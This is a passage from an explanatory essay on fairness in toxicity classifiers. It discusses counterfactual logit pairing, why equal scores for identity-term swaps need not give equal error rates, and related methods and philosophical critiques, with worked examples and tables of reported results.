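How many comments a change in either rate affects depends on how many are toxic. Borkan and colleagues' dataset contains 10,997 comments about homosexuality, about 3,120 of them toxic and 7,880 not. Suppose CLP lowered the TPR on these comments by five points and raised the TNR by two. A site would miss 156 more toxic comments and wrongly flag 158 fewer harmless ones. A smaller share of comments about men are toxic, so a TNR gain of less than one point would offset the same five-point loss there.

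Even when the numbers are equal, the harm depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site deletes it automatically, a wrongful flag silences someone, which is a reason to accept a larger penalty weight. If a moderator reads it first, a wrongful flag may only delay the comment briefly, whereas a missed attack stays online until somebody reports it. Such a site has more reason to use a small penalty weight, or to lower its threshold after training with CLP and have moderators review the extra flags.

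## Why equal scores for swapped texts do not give equal error rates

With a large penalty weight, CLP gave swapped texts nearly equal scores but widened the TPR gap. Garg and colleagues explain that this can happen because equality of odds depends only on comments people wrote, whereas the pair gap also depends on swapped versions that perhaps nobody would write. If two terms occur in different contexts, a classifier can fully satisfy one requirement and completely fail the other.

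Suppose "Christian" occurs only in comments about churches, "Jewish" occurs only in comments about temples, and swapping the terms never changes whether a comment is toxic. A classifier could label every original comment correctly and every swapped version incorrectly. Its error rates on the original comments would be zero for both terms, but every swap would change its label. Another classifier could use only the other words in each comment, and label all the church comments correctly and all the temple comments incorrectly. Its TPR and TNR would be 1 for "Christian" and 0 for "Jewish", even though no swap would change its scores.

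Real contexts overlap, so neither extreme is likely. But much smaller differences between the comments about two groups can also produce unequal error rates.

### A worked example

A hypothetical test set has 100 toxic and 100 non-toxic comments naming each of two terms, A and B. An explicit insult appears in 60 of the toxic comments naming A and 90 of those naming B. The other toxic comments are toxic only because of the term, as in "That's so gay", and look harmless without it. The table compares a classifier that ignores the term with one that uses it.

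| Comments flagged, out of 100 | Ignores the term | Uses the term |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, naming A | 60 | 95 |
| Toxic, naming B | 90 | 90 |
| Non-toxic, naming A | 3 | 30 |
| Non-toxic, naming B | 3 | 3 |

The classifier that ignores the term has a pair gap of zero and equal TNRs of 0.97, but its TPR is 0.60 for comments about A and 0.90 for comments about B. The classifier that uses the term has TPRs of 0.95 and 0.90, but it wrongly flags ten times as many harmless comments about A as about B. It also fails the swap test. If swapping the term makes it treat a comment about A like any comment about B, it stops flagging 35 of the toxic comments and 27 of the harmless ones, so nearly a third of its decisions on comments about A change.

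Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem for the classifier that ignores the term. Let r be the share of explicit insults that it flags and s the share of the other toxic comments. If the comments are otherwise alike, r and s are the same for both terms, and the TPRs differ by

(0.9r + 0.1s) − (0.6r + 0.4s) = 0.3(r − s)

The gap closes only if r = s, but then the classifier flags explicit insults no more often than comments that look harmless, which makes it useless as a filter.

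A perfect classifier would have equal error rates. But 40 toxic comments about A and 10 about B are toxic only because of the group term, so swapping the term would change the classifier's label for at least 50 of the 400 comments. In this example, no accurate classifier can both have equal error rates and give swapped texts equal scores.

### Differences in what people write about each group

A gap in true positive rates can remain even if no comment is toxic only because of its identity term. Comments about two groups may differ in their other words, and some comments may be harder to classify than others.

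Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, showed this with a simple classifier that predicts a person's occupation from an online biography. The classifier adds up a weight for each word, and they set the weights of all listed gender words to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect on the scores, but for most of the 28 occupations the true positive rate still differed between men and women, because other words in the biographies also correlate with gender.

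Ordinary BERT and ALBERT classifiers showed a similar mismatch. For nearly all occupations, swapping the gender in biographies changed the true positive rate (TPR) by less than the difference in TPR between real biographies of women and men. For a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, the two measures had opposite signs.

In HateCheck, the test that Wang and Song used, equal verdicts on swapped texts guarantee equal error rates on only some of the templates. On the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups, a classifier whose verdicts never depend on the group makes the same mistakes for every group. Another 132 templates exist only for some groups, including 81 with reclaimed slurs and 30 with slurs that have a second, harmless meaning. A classifier that handles these badly will make more mistakes on comments about the groups they concern, even if it treats all swapped texts alike.

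### When equal scores do imply a group criterion

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out which group criterion a classifier must satisfy if it ignores an attribute. Let Z be the attribute, such as the group that a comment names, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A classifier f is invariant to Z if

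f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

If swapping the identity term produces X(z), this is counterfactual fairness as Garg and colleagues define it, with a tolerance of zero.

The two possible group criteria are equality of odds and demographic parity. Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of comments about every group, regardless of how many are toxic. Which criterion follows from equal scores for swapped texts depends on how the data arose. In the formulas below, Y is the label, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given".

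- If the label influences the text, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which is equality of odds. For example, a film reviewer decides on a rating and then writes a review to explain it.
- If the text influences the label, and Z and Y may share a common cause but did not affect which texts entered the data, f(X) ⊥ Z, which is demographic parity.
- If the text influences the label, and Z and Y may have affected which texts entered the data but share no common cause, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, which is again equality of odds. This holds only if the association between Z and Y is "purely spurious".

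In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) explain "purely spurious" as meaning that changing either the attribute or the label does not change the other.

The two criteria usually conflict. A classifier flags a share π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR of the comments about a group, where π is the share that is toxic and FPR is the false positive rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the shares flagged differ by

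(π₁ − π₂)(TPR − FPR)

In the comments that Borkan and colleagues released, 28% of those about homosexuality and 15% of those about men were toxic. A classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 for both groups would satisfy equality of odds, but the share of comments it flagged would be almost ten percentage points higher for those about homosexuality than for those about men. Even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity on this data.

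By the theorem, an invariant classifier must satisfy the matching criterion, but a classifier can satisfy that criterion without being invariant because group criteria compare whole distributions, not individual texts.

### What the theorem implies for toxicity labels

Raters read a comment before they label it, so in toxicity data the text influences the label. Veitch and colleagues put helpfulness votes on product reviews in the same category, since readers vote after reading.

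Equal scores for swapped texts would imply demographic parity if the group named and the label had a common cause outside the text. For example, comments from a forum that often discusses Muslims might go to stricter raters than comments from other forums. Equal scores would imply equalized odds if the group named and the label were linked only by how the comments were selected, as when researchers keep every toxic comment about gay people but only a sample of the others. The link between the group named and the label would also have to be purely spurious.

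Asymmetric pairs violate that requirement because changing the term changes the comment's correct label. In the worked example, term A often makes a comment toxic without an insult, so a classifier that reads only the other words misses more of the toxic comments about A.

Excluding asymmetric pairs from the data would not be enough to make the theorem apply. The theorem also assumes that the attribute is independent of the part of the text it does not affect, apart from any effect of how the data were selected. Veitch and colleagues call this kind of restriction the main limitation of their work, since a common cause could link the two. In comments, the topic is an obvious common cause, since a discussion of immigration makes both certain groups and certain insults more likely to appear. The theorem therefore does not cover the different contexts in the argument of Garg and colleagues either.

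### How the data collection changes the criterion

Anthis and Veitch extended the result from an implication to an equivalence. Under their assumptions, a classifier is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies one particular group criterion. They assume that the association is purely spurious, that nothing in the model causes both the protected attribute and the other variables, and that no two causal effects cancel out exactly. They describe three situations, and comment moderation could resemble any of them:

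- The attribute distorts the recorded label but not the true one. Raters might, for example, mark harmless comments as toxic more often when they mention gay people. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- The attribute and the label decide which cases enter the data. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equality of odds.
- The attribute and the other features decide which cases enter the data, as when researchers collect only comments that an older filter flagged. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration, which requires that the same share of flagged comments be toxic for every group, and likewise for the comments that the classifier passes.

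They tested this on census records, predicting who has a high income. They added an invented protected attribute, then introduced each kind of bias in turn. The table shows how far a counterfactually fair classifier was from meeting each criterion, where zero means it met the criterion exactly.

| Bias in the training data | Demographic parity | Equality of odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted labels | 0.0005 | 0.0906 | 0.8158 |
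| Selection by label | 0.1321 | 0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection by features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

Each time, the classifier almost exactly met the criterion the theory predicts and missed the other two. The experiment used artificial biases that fit the theory's assumptions, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

The census experiment with distorted labels suggests that part of a gap in error rates after CLP may come from raters who judge comments about one group more harshly. The fair classifier was less accurate than an ordinary one on the distorted labels (77.0% against 82.8%), but more accurate on the undistorted labels (82.0% against 80.3%).

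### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, make a stronger claim that does not depend on how the data arose. If they are right, a causal definition adds little to counting how many people in each group get a favourable decision.

They first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair predictor bases its output on background factors that the protected attribute does not influence. They assume these factors are independent of the attribute, so the output must be too. For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the estimate of the background factor. A new predictor that repeats this estimate is counterfactually fair, because changing the attribute no longer changes its output.

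Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first part only for simple causal models and rejects the second. Silva co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness with Kusner and colleagues. An appendix to that paper had already shown that demographic parity follows if the attribute and the observed features together determine the background factors exactly, but not in general.

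Silva's objection to the second part is that naming a number "background factor" does not make it a cause of anything. He gives a counterexample with a measurement X, such as a test score, that has mean μ and standard deviation σ within each group. The predictor

Ŷ = (X − μ) / σ

tells how far a person is above or below their own group's average. If X follows a normal curve in each group, Ŷ has the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Counterfactual fairness requires more. A person one standard deviation above average in their own group would also have to be one standard deviation above average if they had belonged to the other. Whether that is true depends on the correlation between the scores the person would have had in each group. No data can reveal this correlation, because nobody belongs to both groups at once.

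The disagreement is partly about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a model, and say that their result applies when one can build a model to suit the predictor. Silva has the stronger argument, because a model built to make a predictor look fair gives no evidence of how people would really have fared.

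Word swaps avoid the problem of unobservable counterfactuals, since a tester can score both versions of a comment. But equal scores for swapped texts do not imply demographic parity, or the reverse. The classifier that ignores the term in the worked example has a pair gap of zero, but it violates demographic parity because it flags 63 of the 200 comments about A and 93 of the 200 about B, although half the comments about each are toxic. Now suppose a site flags the highest-scoring tenth of comments about each group, using a threshold of 0.4 for comments about Christians and 0.7 for comments about Muslims. Demographic parity holds, but a comment that scores 0.5 with either term is flagged only if it names Christians.

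### Evidence from photographs

Jung and colleagues tested this relationship on face classifiers in a study first published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the pairing penalty cut the share of predictions that changed from 10.26% to 2.53% but raised the odds disparity from 47.10 to 51.01 percentage points. For a yes-or-no label, this disparity is the larger of the TPR and TNR gaps between women and men.

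On LFW, the other dataset, pairing raised the odds disparity from 7.66 to 8.74 points. Augmentation with edited images lowered it slightly on CelebA, to 44.71, and raised it slightly on LFW, to 7.86. The increases with pairing are modest compared with the existing disparity on CelebA, but it is clearer that removing three quarters of the changed predictions did not reduce the disparity.

Their explanation involves a feature G, such as hair length, that correlates with the sensitive attribute but is not caused by it. Women in the photographs tend to have longer hair, but an edit that adds a beard or changes the jawline leaves the hair unchanged. A classifier can therefore produce the same output before and after the edit and still rely on hair length.

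They prove a limit on how much harm this can do. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max d(X_G, X_G′)

Here A is the person's sex, Y is the true label and Ŷ is the prediction. X_Y is the part of the image that shows the label, such as hair colour, and the sum runs over all its possible forms. X_G and X_G′ are two versions of the part that shows hair length, and d is the difference in predicted probability between them. In words, the difference in error rates cannot exceed the largest change that hair length alone can make to the prediction, averaged over images with the same label.

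For example, suppose a classifier gives blond people with long hair a 0.9 probability of being blond and those with short hair 0.5. The limit on the gap between women and men is then 0.4. If 90% of the blond women and 10% of the blond men have long hair, the average probability is 0.86 for women and 0.54 for men, a gap of 0.32. If the shares are instead 60% and 40%, the gap is only 0.08, although the limit is still 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees a small disparity when the classifier ignores hair length, but it doesn't prove that the disparity is large otherwise.

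Jung and colleagues tested whether their classifiers relied on hair length by editing it directly. This changed 15.27% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.37% of the predictions of the classifier trained with pairing. They suggest that a network that can no longer use one easy clue relies more on another. In an artificial dataset where they controlled the correlation between the two clues, the odds disparity after pairing grew with the correlation.

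Text has many features like this, because a search-and-replace swap leaves the other words in place. If CLP makes a classifier ignore the word "Muslim", the classifier may rely more on "mosque". None of the studies discussed here applies the hair-length test to a toxicity classifier. A tester could easily do so by replacing context words such as "mosque", leaving the identity term alone, and comparing how much the scores change with and without CLP.

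### Distillation and group methods on images

Jung and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual knowledge distillation. Distillation means training one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher here is an ordinary classifier, which depended less on hair length than the classifier trained with pairing. For each photograph x and its edited version x′, they average the teacher's outputs:

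target = ½ [teacher(x) + teacher(x′)]

The student then learns to match this averaged target, which is the same for both versions. Imitating it should keep the student from relying too heavily on hair length. Training also includes the ordinary loss and the pairing penalty.

They compared this with established group fairness methods, both alone and combined with pairing or augmentation. One of these, reweighting, gives rare combinations of sex and label more weight in training. Another, MFD, is an earlier distillation method designed to reduce differences between groups. The table shows the results on CelebA.

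| Training | Accuracy | Predictions changed by the edit | Odds disparity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 |
| Pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 |
| Reweighting | 95.2% | 5.5% | 24.2 |
| Reweighting and pairing | 95.2% | 4.7% | 25.6 |
| MFD | 94.4% | 4.6% | 19.0 |
| MFD and pairing | 93.8% | 3.5% | 23.3 |
| MFD and augmentation | 93.8% | 3.9% | 14.4 |
| Counterfactual distillation, no pairing penalty | 94.1% | 4.3% | 14.1 |
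| Counterfactual distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 |

Counterfactual distillation reduced the odds disparity from 47.10 to 13.23 points and lowered accuracy by about two and a half points. Nearly all of the effect came from the distillation itself, since leaving out the pairing penalty changed little on CelebA. MFD with augmentation achieved nearly the same result. Adding pairing to a group method made predictions more consistent but slightly increased the disparity in the combinations shown here.

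Editing hair length also affected the student less than the ordinary classifier, changing only 10.85% of the student's predictions. But the method depends on a suitable teacher. On the artificial dataset, the odds disparity was 7.30 points with an ordinary teacher, 12.65 with a teacher trained with pairing, and 4.01 with one trained on data where the two clues were uncorrelated.

Jung and colleagues tested distillation only on images. It would be simple to apply to comments, but a strongly biased teacher could give the student bad targets. Garg and colleagues' baseline gives "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" logits of 3.89 and −3.89. Their average is 0, so the student would be trained to give both harmless sentences a toxicity score of 0.5. The method also gives both texts in a pair the same target, so it does not help with asymmetric pairs.

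### Combined methods tested on comments

Chen and colleagues tested combinations on text from Civil Comments, using counterfactual augmentation instead of CLP. They trained BERT to detect toxic comments and compared comments about women and men. The table shows differences in percentage points. The "group" columns show the rate for real comments about women minus the rate for real comments about men. The "swap" columns show how much the rate changes when the same comments mention women instead of men.

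| Training | TPR, group | TPR, swap | TNR, group | TNR, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2.77 | 2.33 | 1.28 | −0.73 |
| Augmentation | −2.62 | 0.36 | 1.52 | −0.24 |
| Reweighting | 2.09 | 4.92 | 0.39 | −1.05 |
| Oversampling and augmentation | −1.11 | 0.39 | 0.79 | −0.15 |
| Reweighting and augmentation | 0.56 | 1.08 | 0.62 | −0.24 |

The ordinary classifier caught a smaller share of the toxic comments about women than of those about men, yet changing a toxic comment to mention women made the classifier more likely to catch it. Both can be true if toxic comments about women are harder to recognise for reasons other than the gender terms, and the female terms only partly make up for that difficulty.

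Augmentation almost eliminated the effect of the swap but left the difference between the groups nearly unchanged. Reweighting greatly reduced the TNR difference but more than doubled the effect of a swap on the TPR. It probably made the classifier raise the scores of comments with female terms, which offsets the effect of the harder comments but makes the scores of swapped texts less equal.

The combinations improved both kinds of measure. With reweighting and augmentation, the TPR difference between groups was 0.56 points and the swap effect was 1.08. These differences are small, and the group TPR difference varied by more than a point across the five training runs. The study also covers only gender, for which the ordinary classifier already had little bias. It did not test whether the same combinations would work with CLP, or with terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

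### Penalising differences between score distributions

A developer can also add a penalty to the training loss for treating groups unequally. MinDiff, a method from Google, compares the scores of two sets of examples rather than the scores within each pair. TensorFlow includes both MinDiff and CLP in its remediation library and describes MinDiff as the tool for group fairness. Its CLP guide warns that the method may affect performance for some groups, and recommends checking for this and using MinDiff if necessary.

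Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, describe the version of the penalty that uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a toxicity classifier, the total loss would be

ordinary loss + λ · MMD(scores for group 0, scores for group 1)

with both sets of scores taken from non-toxic comments. The MMD adds the average similarity between scores within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between scores from different groups. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. One similarity measure that they use is

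k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / l²)

With the chosen value of l = 0.1, scores of 0.10 and 0.15 have a similarity of 0.78, while scores of 0.10 and 0.40 have a similarity close to 0.

On census data, the ordinary classifier was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive rate gap of 0.12 between women and men. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%. A simpler penalty on the correlation between group and score could not reduce the gap below 0.02. With the correlation penalty, one of Google's production classifiers had a false positive rate for the protected group that was 5.22 times the majority's. The MMD penalty lowered that ratio to 2.82. Prost and colleagues do not identify the product, so this result is not clear evidence about text classifiers.

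Applying MinDiff only to non-toxic comments would be the wrong choice after CLP, because CLP already narrows the TNR gap and tends to widen the TPR gap. According to TensorFlow's *MinDiff overview*, developers can also use MinDiff to balance false negative rates, which would mean comparing the scores of toxic comments.

Veitch and colleagues tested similar MMD penalties on text and measured how often swaps changed the predictions. They trained BERT on Amazon reviews in which they had altered common words, for example by turning "the" into "thexxxxx", to create an artificial link with the star rating. A penalty that matched equality of odds reduced the share of predictions that changed after a swap to 1.4%. The best result with a demographic parity penalty was 2.8%, with a much larger loss of accuracy. Their theorem predicts equality of odds for this data because the ratings come before the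 text.

With real reviews, they swapped positive and negative adjectives and trained BERT to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. The artificial link in this data came from a common cause, and the demographic parity penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps, again as predicted. But when BERT had to predict a product's category, which comes before the text, the same penalty made it more sensitive to them. A group penalty that doesn't suit the data can therefore increase the pair gap.

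The evidence on toxicity is less encouraging. *FFB* (2023), which compares methods for group fairness, tests three penalties on Jigsaw's toxic comments. Fairer results generally came with lower accuracy, and the fairness measures varied a lot between training runs. *FFB* does not combine these penalties with CLP.

Developers can also correct the scores after training. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) applies such a correction to BERT's scores for toxic comments and finds that the choice of threshold strongly affects accuracy and the differences in error rates. But a correction that depends on the group a comment names can give different scores to two swapped texts whose scores CLP had made equal.

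None of these methods removes the conflict in the worked example, where a CLP penalty and a MinDiff penalty on toxic comments would together push the classifier towards uselessness. Before adding a group penalty, a developer should have people sort a sample of toxic comments by whether they would still be toxic with another group's name. If the TPR gap appears only among comments that would no longer be toxic, the asymmetric pairs are the problem, and the developer should exclude them from CLP. If the gap also appears among comments that would still be toxic, a more likely cause is differences in context or in how well the classifier has learned each group's comments, and reweighting or MinDiff is worth trying.

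## How far equal scores for swapped texts amount to individual fairness

Unequal error rates would matter less if CLP fully achieved its aim of treating similar texts alike. The natural standard for that aim is Dwork and colleagues' condition for individual fairness, which requires that the outcomes for any two cases differ by no more than the cases themselves do.

### CLP against the condition of Dwork and colleagues

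In Dwork and colleagues' terms, CLP sets the distance between a text and its swapped versions to zero and puts no limit on any other pair. "You people are disgusting" and "You people are revolting" mean nearly the same thing, but neither contains a listed identity term, so CLP allows any difference between their scores, while Dwork and colleagues' condition would require the scores to be nearly equal.

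Two texts at distance zero from a third are also at distance zero from each other. Suppose a developer excludes the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" but leaves both sentences paired with "That's so Canadian". If the penalty makes the scores equal in both remaining pairs, the first two sentences still get the same score. The developer therefore has to exclude every pair that matches "That's so gay" with a version that deserves a lower score.

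The individual fairness condition must hold for every pair, but CLP lowers only the average score gap across pairs. A low average still limits how many pairs can have large gaps. At λ = 5, Garg and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.002 on short non-toxic comments, so at most 2% of the swaps changed the score by 0.1 or more (0.002 / 0.1, counting each comment equally). At λ = 0.05 the average gap was 0.071, and the same calculation allows up to 71%.

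Dwork and colleagues treat fairness as a fixed constraint and look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies it. CLP instead adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, so a classifier can still score two swapped texts differently if the difference lowers the ordinary loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

On one point CLP comes closer to their framework than it may seem. Dwork and colleagues suggest two ways to measure how much outcomes differ. One is the plain difference in probability. The other, which they consider potentially better, takes the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome and uses the largest logarithm. For scores p and p′, the logit difference that CLP penalises is

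|g(x) − g(x′)| = |ln(p / p′)| + |ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))|

The second measure is the larger of the two terms on the right, so it can never exceed the logit difference. If two comments score 0.02 and 0.06, their probabilities differ by only 0.04, but one is three times as likely as the other to count as toxic. The second measure is then 1.10 and the logit difference is 1.14.

However, these measures apply to the probability of each outcome, and Dwork and colleagues have in mind a classifier that decides at random according to those probabilities. It would have a 49% chance of flagging a comment with a score of 0.49. Few sites would want to delete comments this way, and if they use a fixed threshold instead, nearly equal scores can still lead to opposite decisions.

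Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public. A list of 50 words suits this aim because it is easy to publish and criticise, but in practice the developer usually chooses the words and so decides what counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues' framework also lets society adjust the measure in favour of a disadvantaged group, as some colleges do when they add points to applicants' test scores. CLP cannot do this, because it treats the groups in a pair as interchangeable. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, criticises a related method on these grounds, arguing that it gives up the "awareness" in the title of Dwork and colleagues' paper by requiring the same result regardless of group.

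### Learning a wider notion of similarity

Some methods enforce similar treatment without listing pairs of texts. One is Sensitive Set Invariance (SenSeI), which Yurochkin and Sun (2020) compared directly with CLP. It works on embeddings of whole comments and learns from examples which differences between them to ignore.

To learn this for toxicity, Yurochkin and Sun took training comments and swapped the identity terms in them, using 25 known terms. They ran all versions through BERT and found the 25 directions in which the versions of a comment differed most from one another. The distance between two embeddings x and x′ is then

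d(x, x′) = ‖(I − P)(x − x′)‖²

where P picks out the part of the difference that lies along those directions and I − P removes it. If two comments differ only along those directions, their distance is zero.

During training, SenSeI searches for the most damaging change to each comment. It looks for the x′ that maximises

D(h(x), h(x′)) − μ d(x, x′)

where h is the classifier, D is the difference between its outputs, and μ is a price on distance that training adjusts to keep the average change within a set limit. The loss then includes a penalty on the difference in output at that x′. CLP draws a swapped version at random, so it often picks one that makes little difference. SenSeI can also alter comments that contain no listed term. On the other hand, the altered embedding may not correspond to any comment that a person could write.

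Yurochkin and Sun trained networks on BERT embeddings of online comments. They ran each method ten times, each time with a random 25 of 50 identity terms. Their version of CLP used squared logit differences and a weight of 5. They also tested SenSR, an earlier method that trains the classifier to stay accurate on the most damaging changes. For each test comment with an identity term, they checked whether the decision was the same for all 50 versions, one for each term.

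| Training | Balanced accuracy | Same decision for all 50 versions | Standard deviation of scores across versions | Standard deviation of accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 0.072 | 8.1 points |
| CLP | 79.5% | 76.3% | 0.032 | 5.6 points |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 0.043 | 5.9 points |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 0.029 | 5.2 points |

SenSeI did slightly better than CLP on every fairness measure and slightly worse on accuracy. But its one-point lead in consistency is small compared with the variation between runs, which was more than four points for both methods. The results do not show that the wider search helps much with toxicity.

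Covering every pair is difficult. With either method, nearly a quarter of the comments still got a different decision for at least one of the 50 versions, even though half of the terms were available in training.

The differences in accuracy between groups also shrank. This may still be consistent with the wider TPR gap that Garg and colleagues found, because more than 80% of the comments were non-toxic, so accuracy mostly reflects how a classifier treats non-toxic comments. Balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, became only a little more even with CLP, as its standard deviation across groups fell from 4.4 to 3.8 points.

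In a second experiment, the networks predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the swaps changed gendered words and names. CLP raised the share of unchanged predictions from 94.2% to 97.4%, and SenSeI raised it to 97.7%, with no loss of balanced accuracy. The average difference in true positive rates between women and men fell from 8.0 points to 5.6 with CLP and 5.4 with SenSeI. More equal treatment of swapped texts came with more equal error rates here, probably because gender adds little information about a person's occupation once the rest of the biography is known.

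SenSeI still depends on a word list, because it learned its distances from word swaps. In the toxicity experiment, the search moved only along the 25 directions, so the penalty covered only changes that have zero distance under the learned measure. The method was therefore similar to CLP with a larger set of pairs treated as identical, and it fell short of a graded limit on all pairs.

People's judgements can also be used to decide which texts count as similar, as in the survey that Dorner and colleagues used to choose pairs for CLP. Fleisher warns that asking more people cancels out random mistakes but not a prejudice that most of them share.

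### Who is the individual?

Dwork and colleagues compare people, while CLP compares texts. A comment affects at least its author, the people it names and its readers, and equal scores protect these people to different degrees.

CLP benefits people who name their own group in a comment. It pushes the classifier towards giving someone who writes "I am a gay man" the same chance of publication as someone who writes "I am a straight man". It does nothing for people whose group shows only in how they write. Suppose two people make the same complaint, one in African American English and the other in standard American English. If neither names a group, their comments have no swapped versions, and CLP doesn't stop the classifier from flagging only the first. Developers could fill this gap by pairing comments with versions in another dialect. Dorner and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which Anthony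 Rios automatically rewrote tweets from African American English into standard English to test detectors of offensive language.

Equal scores help the people named in a comment and those who read it if the classifier was missing attacks on one group, but harm these people if the classifier needed the group's name to recognise an attack.

Garg and colleagues' requirement counts as individual fairness, though a narrow form of it, by a test that Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues offer in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* They argue that fairness should rest on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. A single pair of scores, such as 0.98 for "Some people are gay" and 0.02 for "Some people are straight", is enough. A difference in true positive rates doesn't qualify, because the rates describe a whole population of comments and a sample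 can only estimate them. The test can be applied even though nobody wrote the swapped text and so no second person received better treatment.

### Changing a word and changing a person

Counterfactual fairness normally depends on what would have happened to the same person if their race or sex had been different. Several scholars doubt that this comparison makes sense. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission". To judge whether it is true, one has to decide what being Latina consists of and which other facts about Nora would have stayed the same. If race is a social position that shaped her schooling, her neighbourhood and how others treated her, no version of Nora differs in race alone. Keeping everything else fixed makes sense only if race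 is something like skin colour, a view that Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated.

One common answer is to study how decision-makers react to signs of race, such as a name on a job application. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) describes the effect of perceived race as the main way causal inference researchers define the effect of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that the problem remains, because people also disagree about what they perceive as race.

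Garg and colleagues knew of this debate and point out that they change only the words of a comment, not anyone's identity. This answers much of the objection, because replacing "gay" with "straight" is a precise operation, and a tester can score both texts without a theory of what a person would otherwise have been like.

But it does not answer all of it. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that signs of race shape how people interpret everything else about a person, so two people who differ only in those signs are not otherwise identical in any sense that matters. She says explicitly that her objection is not about the practical difficulty of changing someone's race.

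The same can be true of words. "Power" means something very different in "black power" than in "white power" because of the history behind each phrase. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ in the same way. If Kohler-Hausmann is right, we should expect asymmetric pairs like these, and making the swapped texts more grammatical or fluent will not remove them. Her argument has much less force against "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", where the other words mean the same in both sentences.

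She concludes that to detect discrimination, one needs an account of what the categories mean in society and a moral view of what is fair, as well as a measured difference. In CLP, developers make these judgments when they choose the pairs. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions that developers should answer openly, including whom they consulted about the categories and why they count one alternative as more similar than another. The second question arises even for simple comments. The closest counterpart of "Christians go to church" could be "Jews go to church", which changes fewer words, or "Jews go to temple", which preserves more of the meaning.

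### Raising one score or lowering the other

A classifier can make two scores equal by lowering the higher one, raising the lower one, or both. Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. CLP's penalty treats all these changes alike, and it stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount. Adding 2.26 to every logit would raise CLP's score for both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" from 0.14 to the 0.61 that blindness gave them, which would block both writers at a threshold of 0.5.

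Fleisher uses two cases to argue that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. In one, a college admissions system rejects every applicant. In the other, a system that predicts reoffending gives everyone the same unjustified increase in their risk score. Both systems treat similar people alike, yet the people affected can reasonably complain of unfair treatment.

CLP partly protects against this because its cross-entropy loss penalises high scores for comments that raters marked as non-toxic. But that loss averages over all comments, so those that name a small group have little weight.

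Whether a higher or lower score counts as levelling down also depends on the comment, because a higher score for a harmless comment hurts the person who wrote it, while a lower score for an attack hurts the people it targets. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, equality came on balance from lower scores, which helped people who wrote harmless comments but exposed readers to more abuse. The pair gap doesn't measure the direction of these changes, but a developer can check it by counting, for each identity term, how many harmless and toxic comments cross the threshold in each direction after training.

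### Is the conflict with group fairness only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not rest on opposing principles, and that the real disagreement is about what causes the differences between groups. "Treat like cases alike" cannot be applied until someone decides which cases are alike, and that decision can include concern for disadvantaged groups. If a college believes that applicants from one group lose 100 points on an entrance test because of unjust obstacles, it can treat their 1,500 as similar to another group's 1,600. It could pursue the same goal by admitting the same share of applicants from each group. If it believes instead that the difference reflects free choices, it can choose individual or group measures that fit that belief.

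For comments, the corresponding question is why raters mark a larger share of comments about homosexuality as toxic than of comments about men. If the difference came entirely from raters who find any mention of gay people offensive, a developer should distrust the labels. It would then make sense to require equal scores for swapped texts, or to flag equal shares of comments about each group, but not to require equal error rates, because errors are counted against those same labels.

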